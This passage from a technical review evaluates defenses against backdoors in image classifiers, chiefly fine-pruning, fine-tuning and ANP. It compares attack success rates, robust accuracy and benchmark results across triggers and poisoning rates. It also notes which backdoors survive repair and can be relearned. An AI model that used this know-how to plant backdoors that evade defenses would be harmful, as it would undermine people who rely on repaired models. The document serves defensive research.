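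Fine-tuning therefore failed in that network for a reason unrelated to dormant channels. The measurement covers one batch and one attack, so it doesn't rule out dormancy elsewhere. But it shows that a backdoor's survival after fine-tuning is not evidence that the backdoor was dormant. The same fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of a small-patch trigger from 93.79% to 1.70%, so the outcome also depends heavily on the attack.

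Another experiment suggests that clean data do activate the neurons involved in a backdoor. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares unlearning on triggered examples with unlearning on only clean ones, where unlearning means training a model to get those examples wrong. The neurons whose weights changed most in one tended to be those whose weights changed most in the other. A channel that is silent on all clean inputs would receive no gradient from clean unlearning, so its weights would hardly change.

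*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the failure of fine-tuning in terms of the whole network. As the weights moved from the backdoored ones to the fine-tuned ones, the loss on clean data fell steadily, but the loss on the backdoor task stayed low, meaning the network still gave the attacker's answers. Fine-tuning had found better weights for clean data inside a region where the backdoor still worked. This can happen with or without dormant channels.

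A defender could not have used any of these accounts to predict that fine-tuning would remove the sunglasses backdoor but not the Post-it one. The practical case for pruning first therefore rests more on the speech and traffic-sign results than on the theory behind them.

### An unexplained gap on speech

The pruning-aware attack on speech produced a second result that doesn't fit the theory. If pruning a network attacked this way removes only decoy neurons, as Liu and colleagues say, fine-tuning should work about equally well with or without pruning first. On faces, fine-tuning alone and fine-pruning both reduced the ASR to 0%, and on signs they left roughly similar rates of 41.9% and 36.6%. But on speech, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 52.0%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 0%.

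The paper nevertheless describes the two defenses as equally effective against a pruning-aware attacker and does not explain the speech result. One possible explanation is that pruning went beyond the decoys. The defender stops only when clean accuracy drops, and by then she has removed some channels that both the main task and the backdoor use. When the researchers pruned this network, its accuracy and ASR fell together, so any pruning beyond the decoys would have weakened the backdoor. The lower accuracy would also have produced larger gradients in the fine-tuning that followed.

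If this is right, pruning can help even when the backdoor has no dormant channels, because it damages the network enough for fine-tuning to change it. Testing the idea would require pruning only the decoys in one copy of the network and some active channels in another, then fine-tuning both in the same way.

### Three attacks, with one result for each

The tests covered attacks that aimed to send all triggered inputs to one class, to send each class's inputs to a different target, or to cause any wrong answer. Veldanda and Garg note that the other defenses they examined worked only against the first kind.

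All three networks were convolutional with ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot be sure that the defense applies to other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. The traffic-sign attack was the only untargeted one and the only one in which a substantial part of the backdoor survived fine-pruning. One example is not enough to tell whether the attacker's goal, the 50% poisoning rate or the network was responsible.

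The paper reports one value for each combination of network, attack and defense, with no repeated training runs or error margins. At an accuracy of 99% on 1,684 test recordings, the standard error is about 0.24 points, so a loss of 0.2 points could be chance. The large falls in ASR are far outside this error, but it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the attacker trained the network again. That variation can be large, since the sunglasses backdoor survived fine-pruning when Veldanda and Garg trained it with other settings.

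The strongest attack that Liu and colleagues tested was designed to survive pruning alone, not pruning combined with fine-tuning.

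## Measuring whether the repair worked and what it cost

A researcher who planted a backdoor can measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can only measure clean accuracy and run indirect checks, each of which can miss a backdoor.

### Attack success and robust accuracy

Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class, because a network with a low ASR can still misclassify these inputs.

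Suppose a repaired network receives 1,000 triggered images. It assigns 20 to the attacker's target class, 700 to their true classes and 280 to other wrong classes. The robust accuracy is only 70%, even though the ASR of 2% alone would suggest a full repair. If the test leaves out images of the target class, the ASR, the robust accuracy and the share of other errors add up to 100%.

Wu and colleagues found that this missing share was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by a German traffic-sign dataset, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes rises in the same order, from 10 to 43, 100 and 200, and they conclude that the true class is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Low accuracy even without a backdoor is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. A network with no backdoor classifies only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, so even a perfect repair would leave many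 errors there. This can't explain why the missing share is larger for the traffic signs than for CIFAR-10, because ordinary accuracy is higher on the traffic signs.

### The defense effectiveness rating

The defense effectiveness rating (DER) combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy:

DER = (1 + fall in ASR − loss of clean accuracy) / 2

If the ASR rises or clean accuracy improves, the formula counts that change as zero. In the 2018 speech experiment, fine-pruning cut the ASR from 0.770 to 0.020 and clean accuracy from 0.990 to 0.988, so

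DER = (1 + 0.750 − 0.002) / 2 = 0.874

The same calculation for the three ordinary attacks of Liu and colleagues gives:

| Network | Fall in ASR | Change in clean accuracy | DER | Remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Speech | 0.750 | −0.002 | 0.874 | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.703 | +0.024, counted as 0 | 0.852 | 28.8% |

Speech and traffic signs have similar DERs, although the repair almost removed the speech backdoor and left the traffic-sign backdoor working more than a quarter of the time. The speech backdoor started at an ASR of only 77%, so even a perfect repair would have scored 0.885. A DER is therefore hard to interpret without the ASR before and after the repair.

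A defense that does nothing has a DER of (1 + 0 − 0) / 2 = 0.5, so a useful defense should score higher. A defense that ruins the network can also score above 0.5. Suppose a ten-class network has a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 100%, and a defense makes it predict the same class, never the attacker's target, for every input. Clean accuracy falls to 10%, the ASR falls to zero, and the DER is (1 + 1.00 − 0.84) / 2 = 0.58.

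BackdoorBench also has a robust improvement rate, which uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in ASR. For the 2018 traffic signs, robust accuracy rose from 0.8% to 62.2%, which gives a rate of 0.807.

### When a repair counts as a success

Many papers count a repair as successful if the ASR falls below a fixed threshold. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) uses 20%, and so does *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which cites earlier work for the choice. Xu and colleagues use 5%.

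Some of the 2018 results pass or fail depending on the threshold. Pruning alone reduced the ASR on speech recognition to 13%, which meets a 20% threshold but not a 5% one. At 13%, the trigger still works about once in eight attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again. Fine-pruning on traffic signs fails at both thresholds, though that attack was untargeted and its ASR is calculated differently.

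A threshold much below 5% would be too strict for some attacks, because a network without a backdoor also makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that networks never exposed to a blended trigger still assigned 2% to 3% of triggered images to the target class.

A test that sets a maximum attack success rate (ASR) also needs to set a minimum clean accuracy. In one comparison in *Mellivora Capensis*, a model had an ASR of 15.89% after a defense was applied, which is below the 20% limit, but its clean accuracy was only 5.77%.

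A single run with a result close to the threshold is weak evidence of whether the repair worked. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran a set of defenses ten times each against the same kind of attack. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defenses, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between runs for more than half.

### Searching for a trigger before and after

A defender without the trigger can try to reconstruct one. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced a search based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class. For each class, the search looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign clean images from all other classes to it. It changes each pixel according to

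new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × pattern

where m, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces. Gradient descent adjusts m and the pattern to make the network choose the class while keeping the sum of all m values small. This sum is the pattern's size.

If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. The search measures this with an anomaly index:

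anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Suppose the median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 20. A class with a pattern of size 15 has an index of 85 / 29.65 = 2.9. Wang and colleagues treat a small pattern with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. All six of their backdoored networks scored above 3, and the matching clean networks scored below 2. But in a face recognition network covering 1,283 people, the search flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target.

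The search can miss several kinds of backdoor:

- **Large triggers.** On 32 × 32 images of German traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.
- **Many target classes.** With backdoors into more than 8 of the 43 sign classes, small patterns were no longer unusual.
- **Several triggers for one class.** A single search found only one of nine triggers.
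- **Triggers that work only on certain classes.** The search then has to examine every pair of classes. The 2018 speech backdoor is of this kind, because it sends each digit to a different target.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor enough that the search no longer detects it, so a clean result after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, the average index for networks with a small-patch trigger fell from 3.13 to 1.00 after fine-tuning. The search looked only for patterns that worked on 99% of images, and fine-tuning had pushed the ASR below that level.

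Searching for less reliable patterns did not solve the problem. Before fine-tuning, a search that required patterns to work 50% of the time gave a false alarm on clean networks, with an average index of 2.27, and missed one of three attacks. Lowering the requirement to 25% caused the search to miss all three.

The defender can also save the trigger pattern she reconstructs before the repair and test it afterwards. Wang and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition network after pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer. The reconstructed pattern worked 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. They had used the reconstructed pattern to choose which neurons to prune, which probably widened the gap. Fine-pruning doesn't use one, so the two rates might be closer, but the defender can't check this without the real trigger.

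### Rehearsing the repair

The defender can also plant a backdoor in a network of her own, run the whole repair on it with the same settings, and measure the ASR. She must not use the ASR to decide how much to prune, because the stopping rule has to be one she could also apply to the suspect network.

A defender who rehearses on a backdoor she planted has good reason to change her settings if the rehearsal fails, but success shows only that they work on similar backdoors. Xu and colleagues tested three defenses that include fine-tuning, one of them fine-pruning, on BackdoorBench models. The defenses removed the small-patch backdoor described in *BadNets* in all 33 runs, but succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs on four other attacks.

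The training recipe can affect whether the repair works, even when the trigger stays the same. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule used to train the small-patch models, successful repairs fell from 33 of 33 to 15 of 33. A defender should therefore test the repair on backdoors she plants herself, using several triggers and training recipes. This takes a lot of computation for a user who outsourced training because she lacked computing power. She could save time by planting the backdoor in a copy of the suspect network, but a backdoor added late may be easier or harder to remove than one present from the start.

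### The clean-twin test

To measure how much performance a network with no backdoor loses to a defense, Xu and colleagues run the defense on a clean twin of the poisoned model. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins there have a few poisoned images in their training data. The researchers use a twin only if its ASR is below 5%. In a check with no poisoned images, the twin's performance loss changed by at most 0.35 points.

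The test compares three quantities:

- reported cost = the poisoned model's accuracy before the defense − its accuracy afterwards
- twin's cost = the twin's accuracy before the defense − its accuracy afterwards
- interaction = reported cost − twin's cost

On the benchmark's *BadNets* models, fine-pruning cost the twin 1.05 points and the interaction was −1.27 points, both averages over eleven training runs. The reported cost was therefore 1.05 − 1.27 = −0.22, an apparent gain in accuracy. The underlying accuracies, partly calculated from these differences, show where the gain comes from:

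| Model | Before fine-pruning | After fine-pruning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65% | 91.87% | −0.22 points |
| Clean twin | 93.71% | 92.66% | 1.05 points |

Poisoning had lowered the model's accuracy by about 2 points. Fine-pruning recovered a little of that loss, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of the unpoisoned twin, which had no such loss to recover.

The negative interaction doesn't show that removing the backdoor improves accuracy, because the experiment can't separate the effect of removal from the effect of a lower starting accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore also compare the repaired models directly, and the poisoned model still scored about 0.8 points below its twin. Averaged over seven of the benchmark's defenses, the twins lost nearly as much accuracy as the *BadNets* models, 1.98 points compared with a reported 2.34.

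If a user applies fine-pruning to every model she receives, the expected drop in accuracy depends on what fraction of them have a backdoor. If one in ten does, and her models behave like these, the average drop is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × (−0.22) = 0.92 points, even though the benchmark would show a gain.

The ranking of defenses can change too. On these models, the reported drop in accuracy was larger for fine-tuning alone (1.01 points) than for fine-pruning. On the twin, which has no backdoor, fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points, less than fine-pruning did.

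A defender can't build an exact twin because she doesn't know which examples the attacker poisoned. Xu and colleagues suggest substituting a separately trained clean model with the same architecture and recipe. This substitute gave an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-pruning and three other defenses with stable results.

### An undertrained model makes a defense look free

The WaNet attack uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger. On the benchmark's WaNet models, fine-pruning appeared to improve even the clean twin, by 1.68 points. Xu and colleagues traced this apparent gain to the learning-rate schedule.

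Training usually ends with a low learning rate, which lets the weights settle. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 epochs with a gradually falling rate. For WaNet and two other attacks, it lowers the rate only at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. The original attacks used these steps in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, but BackdoorBench stops after 100, so the rate never falls.

The researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives the results for the clean twins, with final accuracies calculated from the other two columns.

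| Recipe | Learning rate | Twin before | Cost of fine-pruning | Twin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | Constant | 91.50% | −1.68 points | 93.18% |
| WaNet, changed | Falling | 94.18% | +0.86 points | 93.32% |
| BadNets, original | Falling | 93.71% | +1.05 points | 92.66% |
| BadNets, changed | Constant | 91.09% | −1.95 points | 93.04% |

The four twins' accuracies differed by about 3 points before fine-pruning and by less than 0.7 points afterward, so the measured change in accuracy depended mainly on where each twin started. An undertrained network gains accuracy because fine-tuning completes its training, and this gain is unrelated to removing a backdoor. In a test with different software, fine-tuning also appeared to improve an undertrained twin, while pruning alone lowered its accuracy.

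Xu and colleagues found that the common final level did not hold for fine-pruning on CIFAR-100. Across the defenses they pooled, though, whether clean accuracy fell or rose on that dataset still depended on the schedule.

A user who receives an undertrained network benefits from the extra accuracy, but she could also get it by ordinary training. It is therefore a mistake to cite the gain as evidence that removing a backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defenses and found two in which such a claim depended on undertrained models. DER partly hides the problem because it counts every gain in clean accuracy as zero. Comparisons between defenses on the same poisoned model are less affected, because the defenses all start from the same accuracy.

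### Relearning after repair

A low ASR shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain enough of the backdoor to relearn it quickly. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

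All five practical repair methods tested had achieved a low attack success rate (ASR), but the backdoor returned in every case after extra training on a few examples. The ASR recovered by about 82% on average for adversarial neuron pruning and about 85% for a fine-tuning method. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same examples, so the repaired networks must have kept some trace of it.

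The researchers also fine-tuned networks on real triggered images with correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. These networks resisted relearning the backdoor. On one set of CIFAR-10 models, average ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the weights from the backdoored ones. They mixed each repaired network's weights with the original network's. With the practical methods, the backdoor began to return when the original made up a little over half of the mixture. With the repair that used the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until the original made up more than 80%. They then designed a repair that uses reconstructed triggers to move the weights further. On the same CIFAR-10 models, it kept the average ASR below 5% after retraining.

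These experiments did not include the 2018 version of fine-pruning. Deleting whole channels might make the backdoor harder to relearn, but the result for adversarial neuron pruning gives little reason to assume so. The risk is greatest if the user later trains the repaired network on data from a source she doesn't control. An attacker may not need this further training, because small, specially computed changes to triggered images also reactivated the backdoor in many repaired networks.

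### What to report about a repaired model

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that only about 5% reported running time and that most did not discuss what the defense does to a clean model. A useful report on a fine-pruned model should state:

- the layers and number of channels pruned, the stopping rule, and whether that rule used the ASR
- the learning rate, number of epochs, and amount and source of the clean data
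- clean accuracy before and after, overall and for each class, on images not used in the repair
- the ASR and robust accuracy before and after, if the trigger is known, along with any DER
- the success threshold, chosen before the test
- the cost of the same repair on a clean twin or a similar clean model, including any gain
- the number of repeated runs, the spread of their results, and the running time
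- for an unknown trigger, which searches and rehearsals the defender ran and which kinds of backdoor they could have missed
- whether anyone tested the repaired model for relearning

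## Scores in later benchmarks and on other kinds of model

### Nine attacks in 2020

Veldanda and Garg retested fine-pruning in 2020 on nine networks they had backdoored themselves. They counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 20%, a limit they considered generous.

| Task | What activates the backdoor | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
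|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A patterned trigger that turns each digit into the next | 97.76% | 97.60% | 95.91% | 57.35% |
| Digits | Fixed noise, learned from correctly labeled images | 89.02% | 99.13% | 100% | 14.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | A yellow triangle and a red square together | 87.71% | 88.26% | 99.90% | 99.62% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | 95.46% | 94.58% | 99.82% | 99.69% |
| Traffic signs | A photo filter over the whole image | 95.08% | 95.37% | 90.06% | 45.50% |
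| Faces | Sunglasses | 97.89% | 97.18% | 99.98% | 95.97% |
| Faces | Lipstick | 97.19% | 97.86% | 91.51% | 90.53% |
| Faces | Lipstick, colored eyebrows or sunglasses, all with one target | 95.84% | 97.31% | 92.22%, 92.24%, 100% | 45.04%, 64.71%, 94.94% |
| Faces | The same three triggers, each with its own target | 95.93% | 96.91% | 91.51%, 91.39%, 100% | 52.36%, 82.34%, 0% |

In the last two networks, any one of the three triggers is enough. The table gives their ASRs in the order lipstick, eyebrows, sunglasses.

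Fine-pruning succeeded only against the noise trigger on digits. The backdoored network's clean accuracy was 89.02%, which is low for such an easy task, and fine-pruning raised it by 10 points. The network's many mistakes on clean images would have produced large gradients during fine-tuning, which probably helped remove the backdoor.

After fine-pruning, the sunglasses trigger still worked on about 95% of faces in two networks but on none in a third, where the lipstick and eyebrow triggers still worked. The same team trained all three networks on the same face dataset.

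These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Veldanda and Garg searched for the training settings that made their attacks most effective, so their networks were probably harder to repair than average. They report one network per attack and don't give the learning rate or the number of channels they pruned. An ASR that barely changes, like the one for the Post-it note, could mean the backdoor is robust or the fine-tuning was too gentle.

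The other defenses they tested also failed on most of the attacks. Neural Cleanse, for example, met the 20% limit on three of the nine networks, and on two of those only after the researchers had given it the target class.

### How BackdoorBench tests a defense

In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues list fine-pruning among the most common baselines but did not rerun it. Many of the scores come from BackdoorBench or from models trained with it. Of the 48 defense papers that Xu and colleagues read, 13 reuse the benchmark's backdoored models, so any flaw in those models can affect many comparisons.

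Wu and colleagues released the first version in 2022. They tested eight attacks, each against nine defenses and with no defense, for a total of 80 pairs. They ran each pair at five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) on four image datasets and five network designs, for a total of 8,000 evaluations. Defenses that repair a trained model received 5% of the training data as clean images.

The 2024 version contains 11,492 evaluations, covering 12 attacks and 16 defenses. Wu and colleagues kept the five poisoning rates and four datasets but changed the networks to PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

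Each defense keeps the same settings throughout. Wu and colleagues argue that tuning a defense for every case would be unrealistic, because a real defender has no rule for choosing the best values. This is a fair test of a method used without adjustment, but a low score can mean either that the method doesn't work on a network or only that its settings don't suit that network.

### Scores on eight attacks

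The supplement to the 2022 paper gives full results for CIFAR-10. The table shows the ASR at a 10% poisoning rate on PreAct-ResNet18, the benchmark's main network. For comparison, it also includes ANP, which prunes the neurons that most easily cause errors when perturbed.

| Attack | Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White 3 × 3 patch in a corner | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% | 0.73% |
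| Blended | Cartoon picture mixed faintly into the image | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.26% | 2.19% |
| Label-consistent (LC) | Patch on slightly distorted images of the target class | 99.92% | 11.34% | 0.44% | 4.81% |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern on images of the target class | 98.27% | 2.37% | 26.20% | 0.01% |
| Low-frequency (LF) | Smooth pattern with no fine detail | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.97% | 0.60% |
| SSBA | Hidden text string that alters each image differently | 97.86% | 74.79% | 83.50% | 0.39% |
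| Input-aware | A new pattern generated for each image | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| WaNet | Slight warp of the whole image | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% | 0.43% |

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less for the LC, Input-aware and WaNet attacks. It had almost no effect against Blended and LF. Fine-tuning alone also reduced the ASR to 5% or less for three attacks, BadNets, SIG and Input-aware.

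A defender cannot detect these failures from clean accuracy. On the four networks where fine-pruning left an ASR above 50%, it lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.34 points, so a defender who looked only at accuracy would have rated these repairs the best.

Wu and colleagues found that most of the defenses in the 2024 version have a low DER against Blended on all four datasets, while most score well against BadNets. A high score on BadNets is therefore weak evidence that a defense works in general.

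### A low ASR without correct answers

Fine-pruning's best scores look less impressive beside its robust accuracy. For the four attacks with the largest falls in ASR, Wu and colleagues report:

| Attack | ASR, fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, fine-tuning | ASR, fine-pruning | Robust accuracy, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC | 11.34% | 59.58% | 0.44% | 13.32% |
| SIG | 2.37% | 69.74% | 26.20% | 20.61% |
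| Input-aware | 1.72% | 90.53% | 0.04% | 44.54% |
| WaNet | 17.10% | 78.29% | 1.09% | 69.73% |

Out of 1,000 images with the LC trigger, the fine-pruned network assigns about 4 to the attacker's class, 133 to the true class and 862 to other wrong classes. The fine-tuned network assigns 113 to the attacker's class, 596 to the true class and 291 to other wrong classes. Fine-pruning has the lower ASR, but the trigger still makes the network misclassify most images, which is enough for an attacker who only wants it to fail.

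Across the eight attacks and five network designs, fine-tuning alone gave higher robust accuracy than fine-pruning in 37 of 40 cases. The three exceptions were all on EfficientNet-B3, in cases where the backdoor barely worked even before the defense was applied.

The benchmark doesn't explain the difference. Pruning may remove the path from the trigger to the target class without restoring the features that the trigger disturbs. Fine-tuning on clean images doesn't train the network to handle those disturbed features. But that would not explain why fine-tuning alone does so much better, so implementation details may also matter.

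### How the poisoning rate affects the result

A higher poisoning rate makes a backdoor stronger in an undefended network. Wu and colleagues found that after fine-pruning, the attack success rate often rises with the poisoning rate at first and then drops sharply. Fine-tuning, neural attention distillation (NAD) and Neural Cleanse, which also retrain the network on clean data, showed the same pattern. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the network and then trains the original to imitate it. The trends were nearly the same when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with five random seeds.

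At low poisoning rates, the ASR after fine-pruning is low partly because the attack itself is weak. Before any defense, BadNets had an ASR of 1.23% at a rate of 0.1%, 50.06% at 0.5%, 74.73% at 1% and 88.74% at 5%. At 0.1% there was hardly a backdoor to remove, so a low ASR after fine-pruning doesn't count as a successful repair.

The sharp drop comes between 5% and 10%, but only for some attacks:

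| Attack | ASR after fine-pruning, 5% poison | ASR after fine-pruning, 10% poison | Original clean accuracy, 5% poison | Original clean accuracy, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.47% | 57.13% | 92.64% | 91.32% |
| Blended | 98.87% | 99.26% | 93.67% | 93.47% |
| LC | 96.71% | 0.44% | 93.29% | 84.59% |
| SIG | 99.79% | 26.20% | 93.64% | 84.48% |
| LF | 98.37% | 98.97% | 93.35% | 93.19% |
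| SSBA | 87.14% | 83.50% | 93.27% | 92.88% |
| Input-aware | 52.74% | 0.04% | 91.52% | 90.67% |
| WaNet | 26.10% | 1.09% | 91.76% | 91.25% |

The attack success rate fell substantially for half of the attacks, changed by less than 4 percentage points for Blended, LF and SSBA, and more than tripled for BadNets.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to heavy poisoning, which makes the network fit clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. They tested this explanation only on plain fine-tuning, not on fine-pruning, and only with the LC attack.

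LC is unusual because the attacker poisons only images of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so a 10% rate means 5,000 poisoned images, which is the entire target class. The training set then has no images of that class without the trigger. The network's clean accuracy falls by almost 9 points, close to the 10% of test images that belong to the class. The defender's clean data include correctly labeled images of this class, so fine-tuning can correct many of the network's mistakes.

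SIG also poisons only the target class, and its accuracy falls by about the same amount. For these two attacks, the drop in ASR probably has more to do with the lack of clean examples of one class than with the poisoning rate.

That can't explain the drop for Input-aware and WaNet, which don't restrict the poison to the target class. Their clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point between the two poisoning rates, yet their ASR after fine-pruning fell to about 1% or less. A worse fit to clean images could still contribute, since BackdoorBench undertrains both networks, but it does so at both rates. The cause of the drop for these attacks is still unknown.

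An attacker who can choose the poisoning rate has little reason to use the highest one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, every backdoor in the table had an ASR above 85% before fine-pruning and still above 5% after it.

### Repeated runs in 2026

Most entries in the benchmark's tables come from a single trained network. In 2026, Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's software to train several networks per attack, again with PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 and a 10% poisoning rate. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 5% or less in all 11 networks.

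This contradicts the 57.13% in the 2022 table. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since eleven new networks all gave the opposite result. Xu and colleagues used a version of the code from July 2025, and its implementation of fine-pruning may have changed since 2022. The supplement and the later online documentation describe different rules for choosing the final pruned network, and a rule based on the ASR could easily select a fully repaired network where another rule would select a partly repaired one. Neither source establishes the cause, so anyone who quotes a BackdoorBench score for fine-pruning should give the version of the code.

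Seven of the eight defenses in this test brought the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all eleven networks, although one of the seven, anti-backdoor learning, ruined most of the clean twins.

The results were very different for four other attacks:

- Blended, with eight backdoored networks
- LF, with five
- FTrojanNN, which hides its trigger by changing the image's frequencies, with five
- Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection in glass, with five

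Of the 69 runs of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on these 23 networks, only one removed the backdoor. Xu and colleagues don't say which defense succeeded, but fine-pruning removed at most one of the 23 backdoors. The 2022 tables also show that fine-pruning had almost no effect on Blended and LF, so the evidence against it is much more consistent for those attacks than for BadNets.

Zhu and colleagues also name Blended and LF as attacks that plain fine-tuning can't overcome. They suggest the reason is that the network already fits clean images well. If so, pruning should help by creating errors for fine-tuning to correct. The 2026 results show no sign that it did, at least at the benchmark's settings.

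WaNet fell between these extremes. The three defenses succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts on networks trained with the benchmark's original learning-rate schedule, and in all 33 attempts when Xu and colleagues lowered the rate during training. Against BPP, an attack whose trigger is a reduced color palette, fine-pruning succeeded on fewer than half of the networks, and fine-tuning alone on at least half.

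### How much the pruning step adds

In the 2022 benchmark tables, which cover eight attacks on five networks, fine-tuning alone left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning in 27 of 40 cases at 10% poisoning. These results don't make the strong case for pruning before fine-tuning that the 2018 results for speech and traffic signs did.

Fine-pruning is supposed to contain the same fine-tuning plus an extra step, so it is odd that it did worse. The results for VGG-19, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, offer a clue. Wu and colleagues report these values at 10% poisoning:

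| Attack | Defense | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 89.36% | 95.93% |
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | 88.08% | 25.42% |
| BadNets | Fine-pruning | 89.23% | 92.61% |
| SSBA | None | 89.48% | 91.86% |
| SSBA | Fine-tuning | 88.20% | 46.28% |
| SSBA | Fine-pruning | 89.40% | 89.66% |

Fine-tuning alone changed these networks considerably, while fine-pruning barely changed their accuracy or ASR. The fine-tuning step in fine-pruning seems to have been gentler than fine-tuning on its own. The supplement lists the same clean data, number of epochs and type of schedule for both, but not the learning rate, so the published settings aren't enough to check this. If it was gentler, the tables understate how well fine-pruning works and don't isolate the effect of the pruning step.

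In the 2026 runs on the BadNets models, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning and fine-pruning each removed all eleven backdoors. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of the clean twins by about a point more than fine-tuning did.

The best evidence that pruning helps is still Xu and colleagues' test on networks they trained with their own code. In that test, pruning all the larger convolutional layers helped, but pruning only the last one, as the benchmark does, did not.

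### Newer pruning defenses

ANP does much better than fine-pruning on the benchmark's main network. At 10% poisoning, it reduced the ASR to 5% or less for all eight attacks. At 5% poisoning, it did so for all except Blended, where the ASR was 11.98%, and LC, where it was 5.06%.

It pays for this in accuracy. Wu and colleagues report losses of 0.3 to 8.0 points at 10% poisoning. For BadNets they also varied the threshold that determines how much ANP prunes, starting from a clean accuracy of 91.32%:

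| ANP threshold | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.93% | 8.09% |
| 0.3 | 87.46% | 2.87% |
| 0.4 | 85.37% | 1.20% |
| 0.5 | 80.17% | 0.43% |
| 0.6 | 70.27% | 0.07% |

A threshold of 0.3 gives higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate (ASR) than 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 makes the network too inaccurate to be useful and barely lowers the ASR further. A defender who sees only the accuracy column would also choose 0.3.

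The repeated runs confirm the advantage on the difficult attacks. ANP succeeded on at least half of the backdoored networks for each of Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool. Xu and colleagues also measured what both methods cost a clean twin:

| Attack | Accuracy lost to fine-pruning | Accuracy lost to ANP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.05 points | 2.49 points |
| Blended | 1.12 points | 3.86 points |
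| LF | 1.08 points | 3.25 points |
| FTrojanNN | 1.04 points | 1.43 points |
| Refool | 0.91 points | 4.72 points |

The ANP column comes from the rule that uses the attack success rate (ASR), which a real defender wouldn't know, so a real defender would probably lose more accuracy. Fine-pruning lowers accuracy less than ANP in every row, but on the last four attacks it still lowers it by about a point and gives almost no protection.

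ANP can also remove backdoor neurons that are active on clean images, because it doesn't rank neurons by that activity. Fine-pruning tends to keep these neurons.

Pruning methods that select neurons by other rules also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that ASR after channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), which picks channels from the weights alone, without clean data, mostly rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that heavier poisoning spreads the backdoor over more neurons, which makes it harder to prune them all without hurting accuracy. EP and BNP, which compare the distributions of activations in ordinary and backdoored neurons, varied widely in success between attacks.

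### Other convolutional networks

The ranking of defenses changes with the network. The next table shows how many backdoors each method reduced to an ASR of 5% or less in the 2022 results on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. It leaves out backdoors whose ASR was below 50% before the defense, including four of the eight on EfficientNet-B3.

| Network | Working backdoors | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
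|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| DenseNet-161 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues did not run ANP on VGG-19 because their version of that network has no batch normalization, which ANP needs.

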